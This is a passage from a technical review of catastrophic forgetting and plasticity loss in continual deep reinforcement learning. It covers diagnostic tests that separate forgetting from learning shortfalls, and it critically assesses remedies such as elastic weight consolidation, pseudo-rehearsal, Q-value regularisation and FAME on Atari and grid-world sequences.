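| Line-following buffer of 15,000 | about five tasks of data | 1.7 tasks, at 300 episodes of 30 steps |

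The buffer size matters most, because only a buffer of 50,000 can hold the whole reaching sequence. The reported 39% accuracy and one of the reward tables are for that size, so Denker and Gepperth almost certainly used it. The estimate of five tasks for the line-following buffer fits the simplified versions, which use 100 episodes per task instead of 300.

The object-pushing results also seem to come from a different design from the one described. If each task combined four consecutive tracks, half the tracks in each task would contain objects to push, and all the single-task rewards would be around 16. Instead they alternate between about 21 and 12, as they would with one track per task. Line following may also have used one track per task, in which case the robot stopped practising the first track after the first task.

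The reaching experiment would be easy to repeat because the code is public and a run takes about 42 minutes in the version without physics, compared with more than 33 hours in the full simulation. Denker and Gepperth ran each configuration once in the full simulation and found the results indistinguishable from those without physics. Fifty seeds for one buffer size would take about 35 hours on a single machine. An accuracy matrix for each buffer size would show whether the agent that kept all its data had forgotten the tasks or never learned them.

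## Telling forgetting apart from failure to learn

A DQN can fall short of the single-task reference on a task it has just finished training on, before any later task could make it forget. In Denker and Gepperth's reaching tasks, this learning shortfall made up nearly two thirds of the gap in accuracy. The shortfall may come from the data the agent trains on or the weights it carries over from earlier tasks, and a method that reduces forgetting may not help with either.

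### What can hold back a new task

With a large replay buffer, the early batches of a new task contain mostly old transitions, so the agent makes few updates for the new task.

Exploration may also start too low. Suppose a reward requires five correct moves in a row, each chosen from four actions, and the inherited Q-values favour a wrong action every time. With ε at 1, the agent acts at random and makes the five moves about once in 1,000 attempts. With ε at 0.05, the chance of each correct move is 0.0125 and the chance of all five is about 3 in 10 billion, so the agent will in effect never see the reward.

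Negative transfer occurs when training on one task impairs learning of another. Suppose the network learned a value of 5 for the best action in some state during the old task, but no action in the new task has a true value above 1. With γ at 0.9, the target for an unrewarded move into that state is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The agent therefore heads for the state, and the false value spreads to the moves that lead there until enough new experience corrects it. Inherited features can also impair learning if they don't distinguish between states that require different actions in the new task.

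*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) uses "primacy bias" to mean overfitting to early experience that damages the rest of learning. A replay buffer that starts empty makes this more likely because the agent draws early transitions more often. With the usual eight draws per step, an agent draws a transition stored at step t about 8 ln(N/t) times by step N, as long as the buffer has not filled up. If updates begin at step 1,000, then by step 100,000 the agent has drawn each transition stored before updates began about 37 times, but a transition from step 50,000 only five or six times.

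*AltNet* (2025) defines plasticity loss in practical terms. A network has lost plasticity if training cannot improve its performance as effectively as it could improve a freshly initialised network's.

Forgetting an older task can also add to the shortfall. If the second half of a new game resembles an old task, the agent could reuse its old skill there. But it may spend so long practising the first half that it loses the skill before reaching the second.

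### Agents that stop learning

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas et al., 2023) provides the most direct evidence of plasticity loss in DQN-like agents. Abbas and colleagues trained Rainbow agents on a repeating cycle of five Atari games, with 20 million frames per visit, and kept the weights and the replay buffer at each switch. The buffer held only a million frames, so the previous game's data were gone after a twentieth of each visit. Dilution by old data therefore cannot explain a failure to learn that lasted beyond that point.

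They compared the agent's learning curve on every visit to a game with that of a fresh agent on its first visit, which is how an agent reset at each switch would perform on average. Rainbow played fairly well on first visits, but on later ones it learned more slowly and usually finished with lower scores, and in some games it eventually showed no improvement at all. A DQN deteriorated similarly in a cycle of ten games. Each curve is an average of only five runs because the experiments took over a month.

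Abbas and colleagues then measured how much the network's weights changed while it played one of the games, Alien. On the tenth visit, the weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, compared with 75% in an agent that had played only Alien for as many frames. The cycling agent's prediction error was large, so it still had more to learn. Fewer than 1% of the ReLU units in the hidden layers just before the output were still active. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and it then passes no gradient to its incoming weights, so those weights stop changing.

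Replacing ReLU with CReLU, which outputs both the positive part of the input and the positive part of its negative, kept about half the units active. Agents with CReLU matched or beat the reset reference on every visit, even in a version with fewer weights than the original. CReLU gave no general advantage when agents trained on single games, so the improvement probably came from preserved plasticity. The agents still had to relearn each game on every visit, so CReLU restored their ability to learn but did not prevent forgetting.

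*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of decline outside value-based learning. The researchers trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The ant walked well until the first change and progressively worse after it. With constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Plasticity loss can therefore occur without a task switch. Continual backpropagation, which keeps reinitialising a tiny share of the least-used units, largely prevented the decline when combined with a slight penalty on large weights.

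Dohare and colleagues caution that a reinforcement learning agent's ability to learn is hard to separate from its ability to collect useful data. Their comparison in image classification was cleaner. They gave a network five new classes at a time while it continued to train on the old ones, and at each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The incremental network was better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and its accuracy was 5% lower at 100.

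Research since then has not settled on one cause. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that before a network fails on a new task, its loss surface loses most of its meaningful directions of curvature, which makes gradient descent ineffective. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) treats every round of reinforcement learning as a new optimisation task because the loss function keeps changing. It reports that a remedy based on this idea improved Double DQN and other methods.

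The length of a task sequence does not reliably predict plasticity loss. Rainbow's good first visits suggest that the problem takes a long time to develop, but *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found it most pronounced early in training, in SAC agents trained on three control tasks with added noise. In the hardest settings, unstable value learning was a bigger problem than plasticity loss, so an agent that stops improving has not necessarily lost plasticity.

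### A fresh network with a failed agent's data

Nikishin and colleagues showed how much damage early data can do by letting a SAC agent collect 100 transitions in a simulated running task, then updating it 100,000 times on only those transitions instead of the usual 100 times. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million more transitions.

Another of their experiments tested whether an agent's poor performance came from its network or its data. A SAC agent with nine updates per step performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights and the same settings, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from them.

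Their remedy was to reinitialise some or all of the network periodically while keeping the buffer. They tested it on 26 Atari games with SPR, a method built on Rainbow, resetting only the last layer every 20,000 steps. The average score, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results, rose from 0.380 to 0.478, where 1 is human performance. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful because it left the new layer with little to learn from.

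The benefit of resets depended on how many updates the agent made per step and how many steps of reward its targets used. With four updates per step, resets improved SPR by more than 40%. With its default of two, they made no difference when targets used three steps of reward, but they helped by up to 40% with 20-step targets, which are noisier. An ordinary DQN makes one update every four steps and uses one-step targets, so it is probably less prone to primacy bias than these agents. The risk rises if an experimenter empties the buffer when the task changes and starts updating after only a few new transitions.

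### When the previous task matters

Plasticity loss should make most new tasks harder to learn, whereas negative transfer depends on which task came before. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* that negative transfer is widespread and that remedies for plasticity loss do not solve it. The details and figures here come from the 2024 version of their study, *Reset & Distill*.

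In one experiment, SAC and PPO agents trained for 3 million steps on each of three robot-arm tasks in sequence: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing an object past a wall, and closing a window. Agents that learned the pushing task from scratch succeeded most of the time, about 80% with SAC. Agents of both kinds that had first trained on sweeping failed completely at pushing. Yet they did much better on the window task that followed, which would be surprising if their networks had lost the ability to learn. This argument is weaker if closing a window is easy enough for even a damaged network to learn, which it may be.

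Common indicators of plasticity loss gave conflicting results. Many of the network's units were inactive, which suggests a loss of plasticity, but its weights were still changing a lot. Four remedies for plasticity loss, including CReLU, still left the network far less successful at pushing than one trained from scratch.

Stronger evidence comes from a variant of an older method, Progress & Compress. The method learns each new task in one network, stores old knowledge in a second, and passes the second network's features to the first through a connection. When Ahn and colleagues reset the first network but kept the connection, it still failed at pushing. It succeeded only when they also removed the connection. Freshly initialised weights cannot have lost plasticity, so the old features appear to have been harmful.

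Ahn and colleagues also ran 780 two-task experiments, covering 39 pairs of tasks with ten seeds each for PPO and SAC. Negative transfer was generally worse with PPO, and it varied greatly with the tasks and their order. Pushing tasks, for example, did little harm to later tasks but were often learned less well when they came second.

Their baseline method, reset-and-distil, works as follows.

1. Train a new agent on the task from random weights.
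2. Collect states from its play, together with its action probabilities.
3. Train a second, permanent network to imitate those probabilities, along with a small stored sample from each earlier task.
4. Add a small sample from the new task to the store and reset the first agent.

The table gives SAC results on two longer sequences, one chosen for little negative transfer and the other for a lot. Ahn and colleagues report transfer as a(i,i) − S_i, so reversing the sign gives the learning shortfall.

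| Sequence | Method | Learning shortfall | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.900 |
| Easy | ClonEx | 0.057 | 0.015 |
| Easy | Reset-and-distil | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Hard | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| Hard | ClonEx | 0.513 | 0.005 |
| Hard | Reset-and-distil | 0.041 | 0.008 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the two columns add up to about 1 in both sequences, so the agents finished with almost no success in either. The sums are approximate because Ahn and colleagues measure forgetting from an earlier best score. The agents had learned most tasks in the easy sequence and then forgotten them, but in the hard sequence they had failed to learn about half of the tasks. ClonEx, which imitates old behaviour, nearly eliminated forgetting on the hard sequence but left the shortfall as large as with fine-tuning. Reset-and-distil removed most of both, but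 it cannot benefit from transfer between tasks because it learns each one from scratch.

Sun and colleagues try to keep that benefit in a method for DQNs and other agents. At the start of each task, they briefly test a network with random weights, the network from the previous task, and a network that combines all earlier tasks. They normally continue training from whichever earns the most reward. If that is the combined network, the new network imitates it early in training instead of copying its weights. The brief test measures how well each network plays at the start, which may differ from how well it will learn. For example, it can't distinguish between two networks that both earn nothing, even if one would improve quickly and the other would not.

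DQNs may suffer less from negative transfer than PPO agents. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) trained both on a maze with nearly identical networks. The DQN represented states similarly if they had equivalent positions in the maze's structure, whereas PPO grouped states that required the same action. On selected Atari games, agents with DQN-like representations transferred better. This evidence is indirect, and a DQN can still carry over misleading values from an earlier task.

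### Five tests and what each cause predicts

To find the cause of a shortfall on a task, an experimenter can save the agent at the switch to that task, including its replay buffer, optimizer state and value of ε, then train several copies from that point with one thing changed in each. The experimenter then compares each copy's score at the end of the task with the score of an unchanged copy and with the single-task reference.

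1. Replace the weights with fresh random ones and reset the target network and optimizer, but keep the buffer and exploration schedule.
2. Empty the buffer and keep the weights.
3. Restart ε where the reference run started it.
4. Train for several times as long, and extend the reference runs equally.
5. Train a new agent on all the tasks together, with as much practice on each as in the reference runs.

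The table shows what should happen to the shortfall under each cause. The last row covers tasks that one network cannot learn together. This conflict affects a new task only if the agent is still training on old data.

| Cause | Fresh weights | Empty buffer | Full exploration | Longer training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diluted batches | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Shrinks as old data leave | No shortfall |
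| Too little exploration | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Shrinks slowly or in a sudden jump | No shortfall |
| Negative transfer | Disappears | Mostly remains | May shrink | May shrink | Usually none |
| Primacy bias | Disappears | Remains or grows | Mostly remains | Remains or shrinks slowly | Usually none |
| Plasticity loss | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Remains or grows | None at first, may appear late |
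| Conflicting tasks or too small a network | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Shrinks as old data leave | Shortfall |

Diluted batches and conflicting tasks predict the same results until joint training, the test that made conflict an unlikely explanation in the parking study.

The predictions are less clear when causes combine. A fresh network with an old buffer will relearn the old Q-values, so the old data can cause negative transfer again. If neither fresh weights nor an empty buffer helps alone, the next step is to try both together. Resetting the weights, buffer, optimizer and exploration reproduces the single-task reference run, so this copy should have no shortfall. If a shortfall remains, some other setting differs between the sequence and the reference runs.

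Before running the exploration test, it is worth checking whether the buffer already contains rewards. Nikishin and colleagues found an agent that had learned nothing in a task with rare rewards, although about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal. Resets fixed the problem without any change to exploration.

Training from fresh weights removes negative transfer, primacy bias and plasticity loss all at once, so separating them requires further runs. If the shortfall changes a lot when a different task of the same length comes first, negative transfer is the likely cause. A shortfall caused by plasticity loss should grow with the total amount of earlier training. One caused by primacy bias should shrink if the agent makes fewer updates per step or collects more data before its first update.

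Comparing networks on fixed data rules out exploration as the cause of a failure to learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) trained an agent on the Atari game Up n Down for 200 million frames, saved its policy every 10 million, and used each saved policy to create a supervised problem of predicting the total reward that would follow each state. A network trained on these problems in order lost plasticity, although it never had to explore. To apply this to a DQN, one can train the inherited network and a fresh one to predict the single-task agent's returns from the same stored states. If only the fresh network learns to do so, the inherited weights are the cause.

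Resets can be used for diagnosis even when they would be a bad remedy. A copy with fresh weights has lost every earlier skill. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026), a study of plasticity loss in teams of agents trained with value-based methods, warns that resetting much of a network can erase earlier knowledge and slow learning after a task change.

### Whether a lost skill is erased or out of reach

Even after tests show that an agent learned a task and later lost it, its network may still hold some of the knowledge. One way to check is to measure how quickly the agent relearns the task, as in the early experiments that French describes. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) traces this measure to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus and notes that it needs an explicit criterion for mastery. If a fresh agent takes 200,000 steps to reach 90% of the reference score and the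 old agent takes 50,000, the saving is 75%.

The replay buffer has to be empty at the start, or old transitions could account for the recovery. Both agents also need the same exploration schedule. But the old agent may still learn quickly because it learned useful general skills from other tasks. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), an image network learned its second task more slowly than its first, but later new tasks became progressively easier. A fairer comparison is therefore with an agent trained on the same sequence without the old task. The image network also needed less retraining each time it returned to a task, so savings from different numbers of visits are not comparable.

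Lillo and Cheney measured recovery as the number of steps an agent needs to reach their 90% threshold when a task returns. Agents trained from scratch took 7.75 million steps, with a 95% interval of ±2.19 million, and fine-tuned agents took 6.55 ± 2.42 million. These intervals overlap too much to show clearly that fine-tuned agents recover faster. TeLAPA took 3.35 ± 2.09 million steps, but it draws on its stored policies, so its speed is weak evidence of what a single network retains.

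Plasticity loss also slows relearning, so slow relearning does not prove that an agent has forgotten a task. Plasticity loss had this effect when Rainbow cycled through different Atari games. When Rainbow cycled through versions of one game, Freeway, it recovered faster on each return and exceeded its earlier scores. It may have remembered each version, or practice on the other, similar versions may have helped.

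The other test is a linear probe, which involves freezing every layer except the last and training a new output layer on data from the old task. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines representation forgetting as the drop in the probe's accuracy between an earlier and a later version of the network.

Probes often recover much of what a network seems to have forgotten. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports an image classifier whose outputs showed complete forgetting of its first task. A probe scored 0.616 on that task just after the classifier was trained on it and 0.468 at the end of the sequence, 76% of its earlier score. Probes on the three earlier blocks of layers scored no lower at the end, so the damage was in the last block and the output layer.

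That 76% overstates how much the network remembered, because a probe can also do well with features learned for other purposes. As a control, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested a probe on an image network trained without any examples of one class. The probe still identified 45% of that class, compared with 98% for a probe on a network trained on it.

The probe's score before the network trained on the task is therefore the right baseline. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated an experiment from *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) and found that probe accuracy on one task quickly fell back to its level before training on that task. Suppose the probe in the earlier example had scored 0.40 before any training on the first task. The network would then have gained 0.216 and kept 0.068 of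 it, so retention would be 31% instead of 76%.

These probe results come from image classification, and a DQN needs a slightly different procedure. One can save a copy of the agent when it finishes the old task and record the states that copy visits. After the agent has trained on later tasks, one can freeze its other layers and train a new output layer to reproduce the saved copy's Q-values in those states. The agent then plays the old task using the new layer. If it plays well, and a network that never trained on the task does not after the same procedure, the later training left enough of the old features intact and mainly damaged the output layer. If it plays badly, the knowledge may still survive in a form that one linear layer cannot recover, and relearning with all layers trainable could still be fast.

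## Testing whether a remedy reaches single-task performance

A remedy for forgetting is fully successful if, after training on a sequence of tasks, one agent performs each task as well as a separate agent trained on that task alone. Researchers have often used easier standards, such as human scores, published scores or the agent's own best result.

### Protecting the weights that matter most

Elastic weight consolidation slows down changes to the weights that an old task depends on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. When the agent finishes task A, the program saves its weights θ* and estimates the importance F of each one. During task B, it minimises

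L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here L_B is the ordinary loss on the new task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The importance values F_i come from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For a network that outputs Q-values, F_i is roughly the average squared rate at which the outputs change with weight i. In the Bayesian reasoning behind the penalty, training on A gives a probability distribution for each weight, a bell curve centred on θ* that is narrow where a small change would harm performance on A. This distribution is then the prior for learning B.

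The earlier example with two tasks and four weights shows what the penalty can and cannot do. Both features are 1 in A's state, so every weight has an importance of 1. After training on A, the weights are (0.5, 0.5) for left and (0, 0) for right. If B's loss is the sum of its two squared errors, training on B with the penalty moves left's first weight to 0.5λ/(2 + λ) and right's first weight to 2/(2 + λ). The other two weights don't change.

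| λ | Values in A (left, right) | Values in B (left, right) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00 | Forgets A |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.50 | Right choice in both |
| 8 | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.20 | Fails to learn B |

The agent chooses correctly in both tasks when λ is between 1 and 4, although some of its values are far from their targets. A smaller λ leads to forgetting, and a larger one leads to a learning shortfall instead.

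No value of λ produces the exact solution, in which left's weights are (0, 1). Reaching it requires lowering one weight by 0.5 and raising the other by 0.5, which leaves A's value unchanged. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it penalizes both changes. The full Fisher matrix would account for the two changes cancelling out in A's value, but it has an entry for every pair of weights, which is a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

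### Ten Atari games with return visits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the penalty on ten sets of ten Atari games, with four seeds for each set. They drew the games from 19 that a DQN could learn to play at human level within 50 million frames when trained on one game alone. The agent played the games in each set in random order and returned to them several times.

The score for each game was 0 for random play and 1 for human level or above, so the maximum total for the ten games was 10. Ten separate DQNs should come close to that maximum, given how Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose the games. With plain training, the total stayed below 1, and the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With the penalty, it learned several but did not reach the score of ten separate DQNs.

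Capping scores at human level makes this a lenient test. If a DQN trained alone plays a game at five times human level and the sequential agent ends at human level, both score 1.

The agent also had help from a separate replay buffer and exploration schedule for each game, some game-specific parameters in each layer, and a network with about four times as many parameters as a standard DQN. A separate model recognised the game from the pixels, and giving the agent the game's true identity instead improved the result only modestly. Anyone repeating the experiment will have to choose a buffer size, since the paper gives 500,000 transitions in one place and 50,000 in another.

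The return visits matter most for interpreting the result because they make the final total reflect fresh practice as well as memory. The program applied the penalty to a game only after the agent had played it for 20 million frames, and the two agents' scores began to separate when protected games came up again.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues looked for the cause of the remaining gap by adding noise to the weights of a DQN trained only on Breakout. Noise concentrated on weights estimated to be unimportant did less damage than uniform noise, so the importance estimates were useful. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect did as much damage as noise that merely favoured unimportant weights, which showed that the estimates understated the importance of some weights.

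### The same penalty without return visits

Atkinson, McCane and colleagues (2018), in *Pseudo-Rehearsal*, compared elastic weight consolidation with their own method under harder conditions. Their DQN learned Road Runner, Boxing and James Bond in that order, without returning to any game. It had no game-specific parameters, and it trained on each new game for 20 million frames. In these experiments, from the 2020 revision of the paper, the DQN forgot much more with either elastic weight consolidation or a more compact version of it than with their own method.

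Atkinson and colleagues then made the problem easier by cutting training on each new game to 5 million frames and requiring the network to preserve only its policy (its action probabilities) instead of its Q-values. With either version of the penalty, the network now retained the old games while learning new ones. The researchers report that both changes were necessary, although this test used a single seed. It makes sense that a policy is easier to preserve, since in the small example with λ = 2, the agent's choices in A survive even though its values do not.

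Later results are mixed too. The penalty reduced forgetting only slightly in the parking study, where the agent used PPO. Poole and colleagues applied it to a DQN in 2026 and found that it helped in a sequence of grid-world rooms. In Catcher, the agent forgot little, but its return on the fastest version of the game averaged only 53, compared with 149 for an ordinary DQN. The penalty therefore reduced the part of the reference gap caused by forgetting but increased the part caused by learning a new task poorly.

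### Rehearsing imitation screens

Atkinson and colleagues' method lets the network's weights change but tries to keep its outputs for the old games steady. An agent could do this by practising on screens saved from those games, but they wanted to avoid storing any. They used pseudo-rehearsal, in which a generative network produces imitation screens from the old games for the agent to practise on.

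1. Train a new, short-term DQN on the game with the ordinary DQN loss.
2. Train a long-term DQN to reproduce the short-term network's Q-values on real screens from the new game, and its own earlier Q-values on imitation screens from the old games.
3. Train a new generator on a mixture of real screens from the new game and imitation screens from the previous generator.
4. Clear the short-term network and its replay buffer.

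The long-term network minimises the average over a batch of

α L_D + (1 − α) L_PR

L_D = Σ_a [Q(s, a; θ) − Q(s, a; θ_short)]²

L_PR = Σ_a [Q(s̃, a; θ) − Q(s̃, a; θ_old)]²

In these formulas, s is a real state from the new game, s̃ is an imitation state, θ_short is the short-term network and θ_old is the long-term network as it was before the new game. The sums run over all 18 actions. Atkinson and colleagues set α to 0.55 and got similar results with 0.35 and 0.75.

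Neither part of this loss contains a reward or a target computed from the next state. The short-term network handles the moving targets of Q-learning, and the long-term network only has to copy finished values. When a single DQN did both, it learned new games more slowly and less well. Reset-and-distil, described in the previous section, divides the work the same way but stores real states.

The generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated screens from real ones. After the agent has learned T games, 1/T of the generator's training data comes from the newest game and the rest from the previous generator. When the agent learns its third game, it therefore practises the first on screens from a generator that was itself trained on generated screens of that game.

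The method kept all three games. The table compares its final scores with those of published DQNs, each trained on one game.

| Game | Pseudo-rehearsal | Published single-task DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 22,042 | 18,257 | 7,845 |
| Boxing | 82 | 72 | 4 |
| James Bond | 468 | 577 | 407 |

Atkinson and colleagues conclude that their agent plays as well as independent models. It scored higher than the published DQNs on Road Runner and Boxing, but 19% lower on James Bond. Forgetting cannot explain this shortfall, because James Bond was the last game in the sequence. The long-term network may have copied the short-term one imperfectly, or the short-term network may itself have been weaker than the published DQN. The shortfall could also be chance, since scores vary a lot between episodes and the experiment had only three seeds.

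The published scores are also a questionable reference for the other two games. Atkinson and colleagues changed the DQN's settings because this helped it learn individual games faster. If their settings also lead to higher final scores, the published scores are too low to serve as upper bounds, and the agent could have lost some skill at Road Runner and still beaten 18,257.

The experiment's own short-term DQNs were a better reference. Each was a fresh network trained on one game with the same code, which makes it a single-task run. Comparing its score with the long-term network's score on the same game, both right after copying and at the end of the sequence, would separate losses in copying from losses during later games.

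### Rehearsal with the same amount of memory

Atkinson and colleagues compared imitation screens with real ones in two ways. An agent that rehearsed real screens from the old games' replay buffers did about as well as pseudo-rehearsal, but slightly better on Road Runner. Another agent could store only as many real screens as would fit in the memory the generator used. It forgot Road Runner about as quickly as an agent with no protection against forgetting, and it kept about half of its performance on Boxing.

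By a rough calculation from the layer sizes, the generator has 3.9 million weights, which take up about 16 megabytes. A state of four Atari frames takes 28 kilobytes uncompressed, so the memory-limited agent could have stored only about 550 states from all its old games, while pseudo-rehearsal drew on 250,000 generated states at a time. The result shows that a generator can be a compact memory, but the comparison was with a weak version of rehearsal, which could have stored more states by compressing them.

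Atkinson and colleagues also tested a longer sequence, adding Pong, Atlantis and Qbert, enlarging both networks and doubling the long-term training time. The agent using pseudo-rehearsal forgot substantially, with a mostly gradual decline on the earlier games. An agent that rehearsed real screens did not show this decline, so the long-term DQN had enough capacity for the games, and the generator's imitation screens caused the decline. Forgetting was modest when the network had to preserve only its policy. These runs used one seed, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but they still limit the claim about single-task performance to three games.

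### Holding stored Q-values in place

Poole and colleagues returned to real screens in May 2026. Their method, Q-value regularisation, keeps a separate store of old states along with the Q-values that the network gave them. It adds a penalty to the DQN loss whenever the current values drift from the stored ones:

penalty = (λ/N) Σ [Q(s, a; θ) − Q_stored(s, a)]²

The sum runs over a batch of N = 256 stored samples, and λ is 1. The stored values are fixed, so this part of the loss does not depend on estimates for the next state and avoids the unanchored targets that can harm ordinary replay from a reservoir.

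The penalty preserves wrong values as firmly as right ones. In the basic version, the program takes 10,000 samples from the replay buffer when a task ends. The buffer covers only the last sixth of the task, so all the samples come from the end of training. If the agent is playing badly at that point, the penalty will hold it to its wrong values from then on. Poole and colleagues made three changes.

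- Continuous collection adds 64 samples to the store every 2,000 steps, which comes to 9,600 over a task.
- Refreshing recalculates the stored Q-values for the current task every 2,000 steps.
- Immediate use applies the penalty as soon as the store contains any samples, instead of waiting for the first task to end.

They tested the method on the repeated five-task sequences described earlier. The table shows average returns in the grid-world rooms. The agent earns 1 for reaching a staircase and loses 0.001 per step, so the maximum return is just below 1. The averages cover all four cycles, so they include the period before the agent had learned the tasks.

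| Agent | Plain room | Dark | Monsters | Traps | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Double DQN | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| DQN with a buffer of 1.5 million | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Basic Q-value regularisation | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| With all three changes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The full method had the highest average in every room, with standard errors below 0.005. It had more memory than the ordinary DQN because its store could hold 100,000 samples in addition to the replay buffer. The extra memory is unlikely to explain the result, because the method also beat the DQN with the much larger buffer, and Poole and colleagues found that it could maintain its performance with a store of 25,000 samples.

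The three changes depend on one another. The next table gives the average return on the first task of each sequence when Poole and colleagues added the changes separately and together.

| Version | Rooms | Flappy Bird | Catcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.53 | 71 | 480 |
| Refreshing only | 0.73 | 75 | 481 |
| Continuous collection only | 0.17 | 52 | 366 |
| Collection and refreshing | 0.75 | 88 | 482 |
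| Collection and immediate use | 0.92 | 32 | 337 |
| All three | 0.94 | 95 | 500 |

Continuous collection alone worsened results in all three sequences, although Poole and colleagues describe it in their text as an improvement in the rooms. This is probably because it fills the store with values from early in training, when the network's estimates are poor, and those values stay there without refreshing. Immediate use made the biggest difference in the rooms, while refreshing mattered more in the other two sequences. Adopting only part of the method could easily produce an agent worse than a plain DQN.

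### Why a full cycle of data was not enough

The DQN with a buffer of 1.5 million transitions, which held a full cycle, still lost performance in later cycles of the rooms and Flappy Bird, though not in Catcher. Missing data therefore cannot fully explain forgetting.

Some of what looks like forgetting in the rooms may be unstable value learning, which more old data would not fix. An ordinary DQN uses the same network to choose the best next action and to estimate its value, so an action that the network overrates by chance is likely to be chosen and to enter the target with its inflated value. Double DQN reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and estimating its value with the other. With the ordinary buffer of 50,000, this small change raised the average return over the five tasks in the rooms from 0.60 to 0.77. Making the buffer 30 times larger instead raised it only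 to 0.67.

The pattern was reversed in Catcher, where the average return over the five tasks was 284 for the DQN, 266 for Double DQN and 467 for the DQN with the large buffer. Missing data probably caused most of the loss there. Q-value regularisation did well in both cases, averaging 496 in Catcher, perhaps because it supplies both old data and steady targets. Poole and colleagues also found that the size of the Q-values jumped at task switches in failed runs of the basic method, and that the full method made these transitions smoother.

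Training an agent with both a large replay buffer and Double DQN would test this explanation, but the comparison did not include one. Such an agent would also be a natural baseline for any new remedy, because it only combines existing methods.

### Scores scaled by the agent's own best

Poole and colleagues scaled their transfer scores by each agent's own best return and did not compare their agents with single-task runs.

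The average of these scores is less informative than it looks. Each training period begins where the previous one ended, so the changes over all 20 periods add up to the final return minus the initial one. Poole and colleagues multiply the scores by 10, so doubling the overall average gives the agent's total rise as a fraction of its best return. In Flappy Bird, this fraction is 0.79 for the DQN, 0.74 for elastic weight consolidation and 0.81 for the full version of Q-value regularisation. These values are close, even though the agents' average returns over the five tasks were 33, 26 and 42, respectively.

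The missing single-task reference matters more in Flappy Bird than in the plain room, where the reward sets a limit just below 1 and the agent came close to it. Poole and colleagues note that some gaps between pipes in the harder versions of Flappy Bird are nearly impossible to fly through, so nobody can tell from the rules what a good score would be. The full method averaged 9.6 on the hardest version, twice the DQN's average. A fresh DQN trained only on that version might score 10, in which case the remedy nearly closed the gap to single-task performance, or 30, in which case most of that gap remains.

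Single-task runs of 1.2 million steps, the total each task receives over its four visits, would settle this. The tasks within each sequence are also variations on one game and always come in the same order. Poole and colleagues list sequences of entirely different tasks as future work.

### A second network that copies choices

Sun and colleagues did use different games in March 2026. Their method, FAME, trains a fast learner on the current task and keeps a second network, the meta learner, for everything learned so far. The previous section described how the fast learner chooses its starting point. The meta learner works by imitation. During the last 12,000 of a task's 500,000 steps, the program stores each state and the action the agent took. When the task ends, it trains the meta learner on the stored pairs from all tasks, maximising the sum of

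log π(a|s), where π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

The temperature τ is 1 in these experiments. The formula turns the network's outputs into action probabilities, and training makes the stored actions more probable. Copying actions instead of Q-values prevents a game with large rewards from dominating the others. But the outputs no longer estimate reward, so the fast learner cannot continue Q-learning directly from the meta learner's weights.

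The tests used simplified versions of Breakout, Space Invaders and Freeway. Each sequence had seven visits in random order, so games often repeated. Sun and colleagues ran ten sequences with three seeds each. Seven visits produced 84,000 stored pairs and the store had room for 100,000, so the method never discarded any.

The results table has no single-task scores, but they can be roughly estimated from one of the comparison agents. This agent started with fresh random weights at every switch, so by the end it could play only the last game. Space Invaders came last in one of the ten sequences. If the agent scored about 33 on Space Invaders in that sequence and close to zero in the others, its average for the game would be the reported 3.29. The same calculation works for the other games, and the reported standard errors fit this pattern.

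| Game | Sequences ending with it | Fresh weights at each switch | Ordinary fine-tuning | FAME | Estimated single-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 6.51 | 10.62 | 14.54 | 11 |
| Space Invaders | 1 | 3.29 | 4.95 | 18.72 | 33 |
| Freeway | 3 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.69 | 2.5 |

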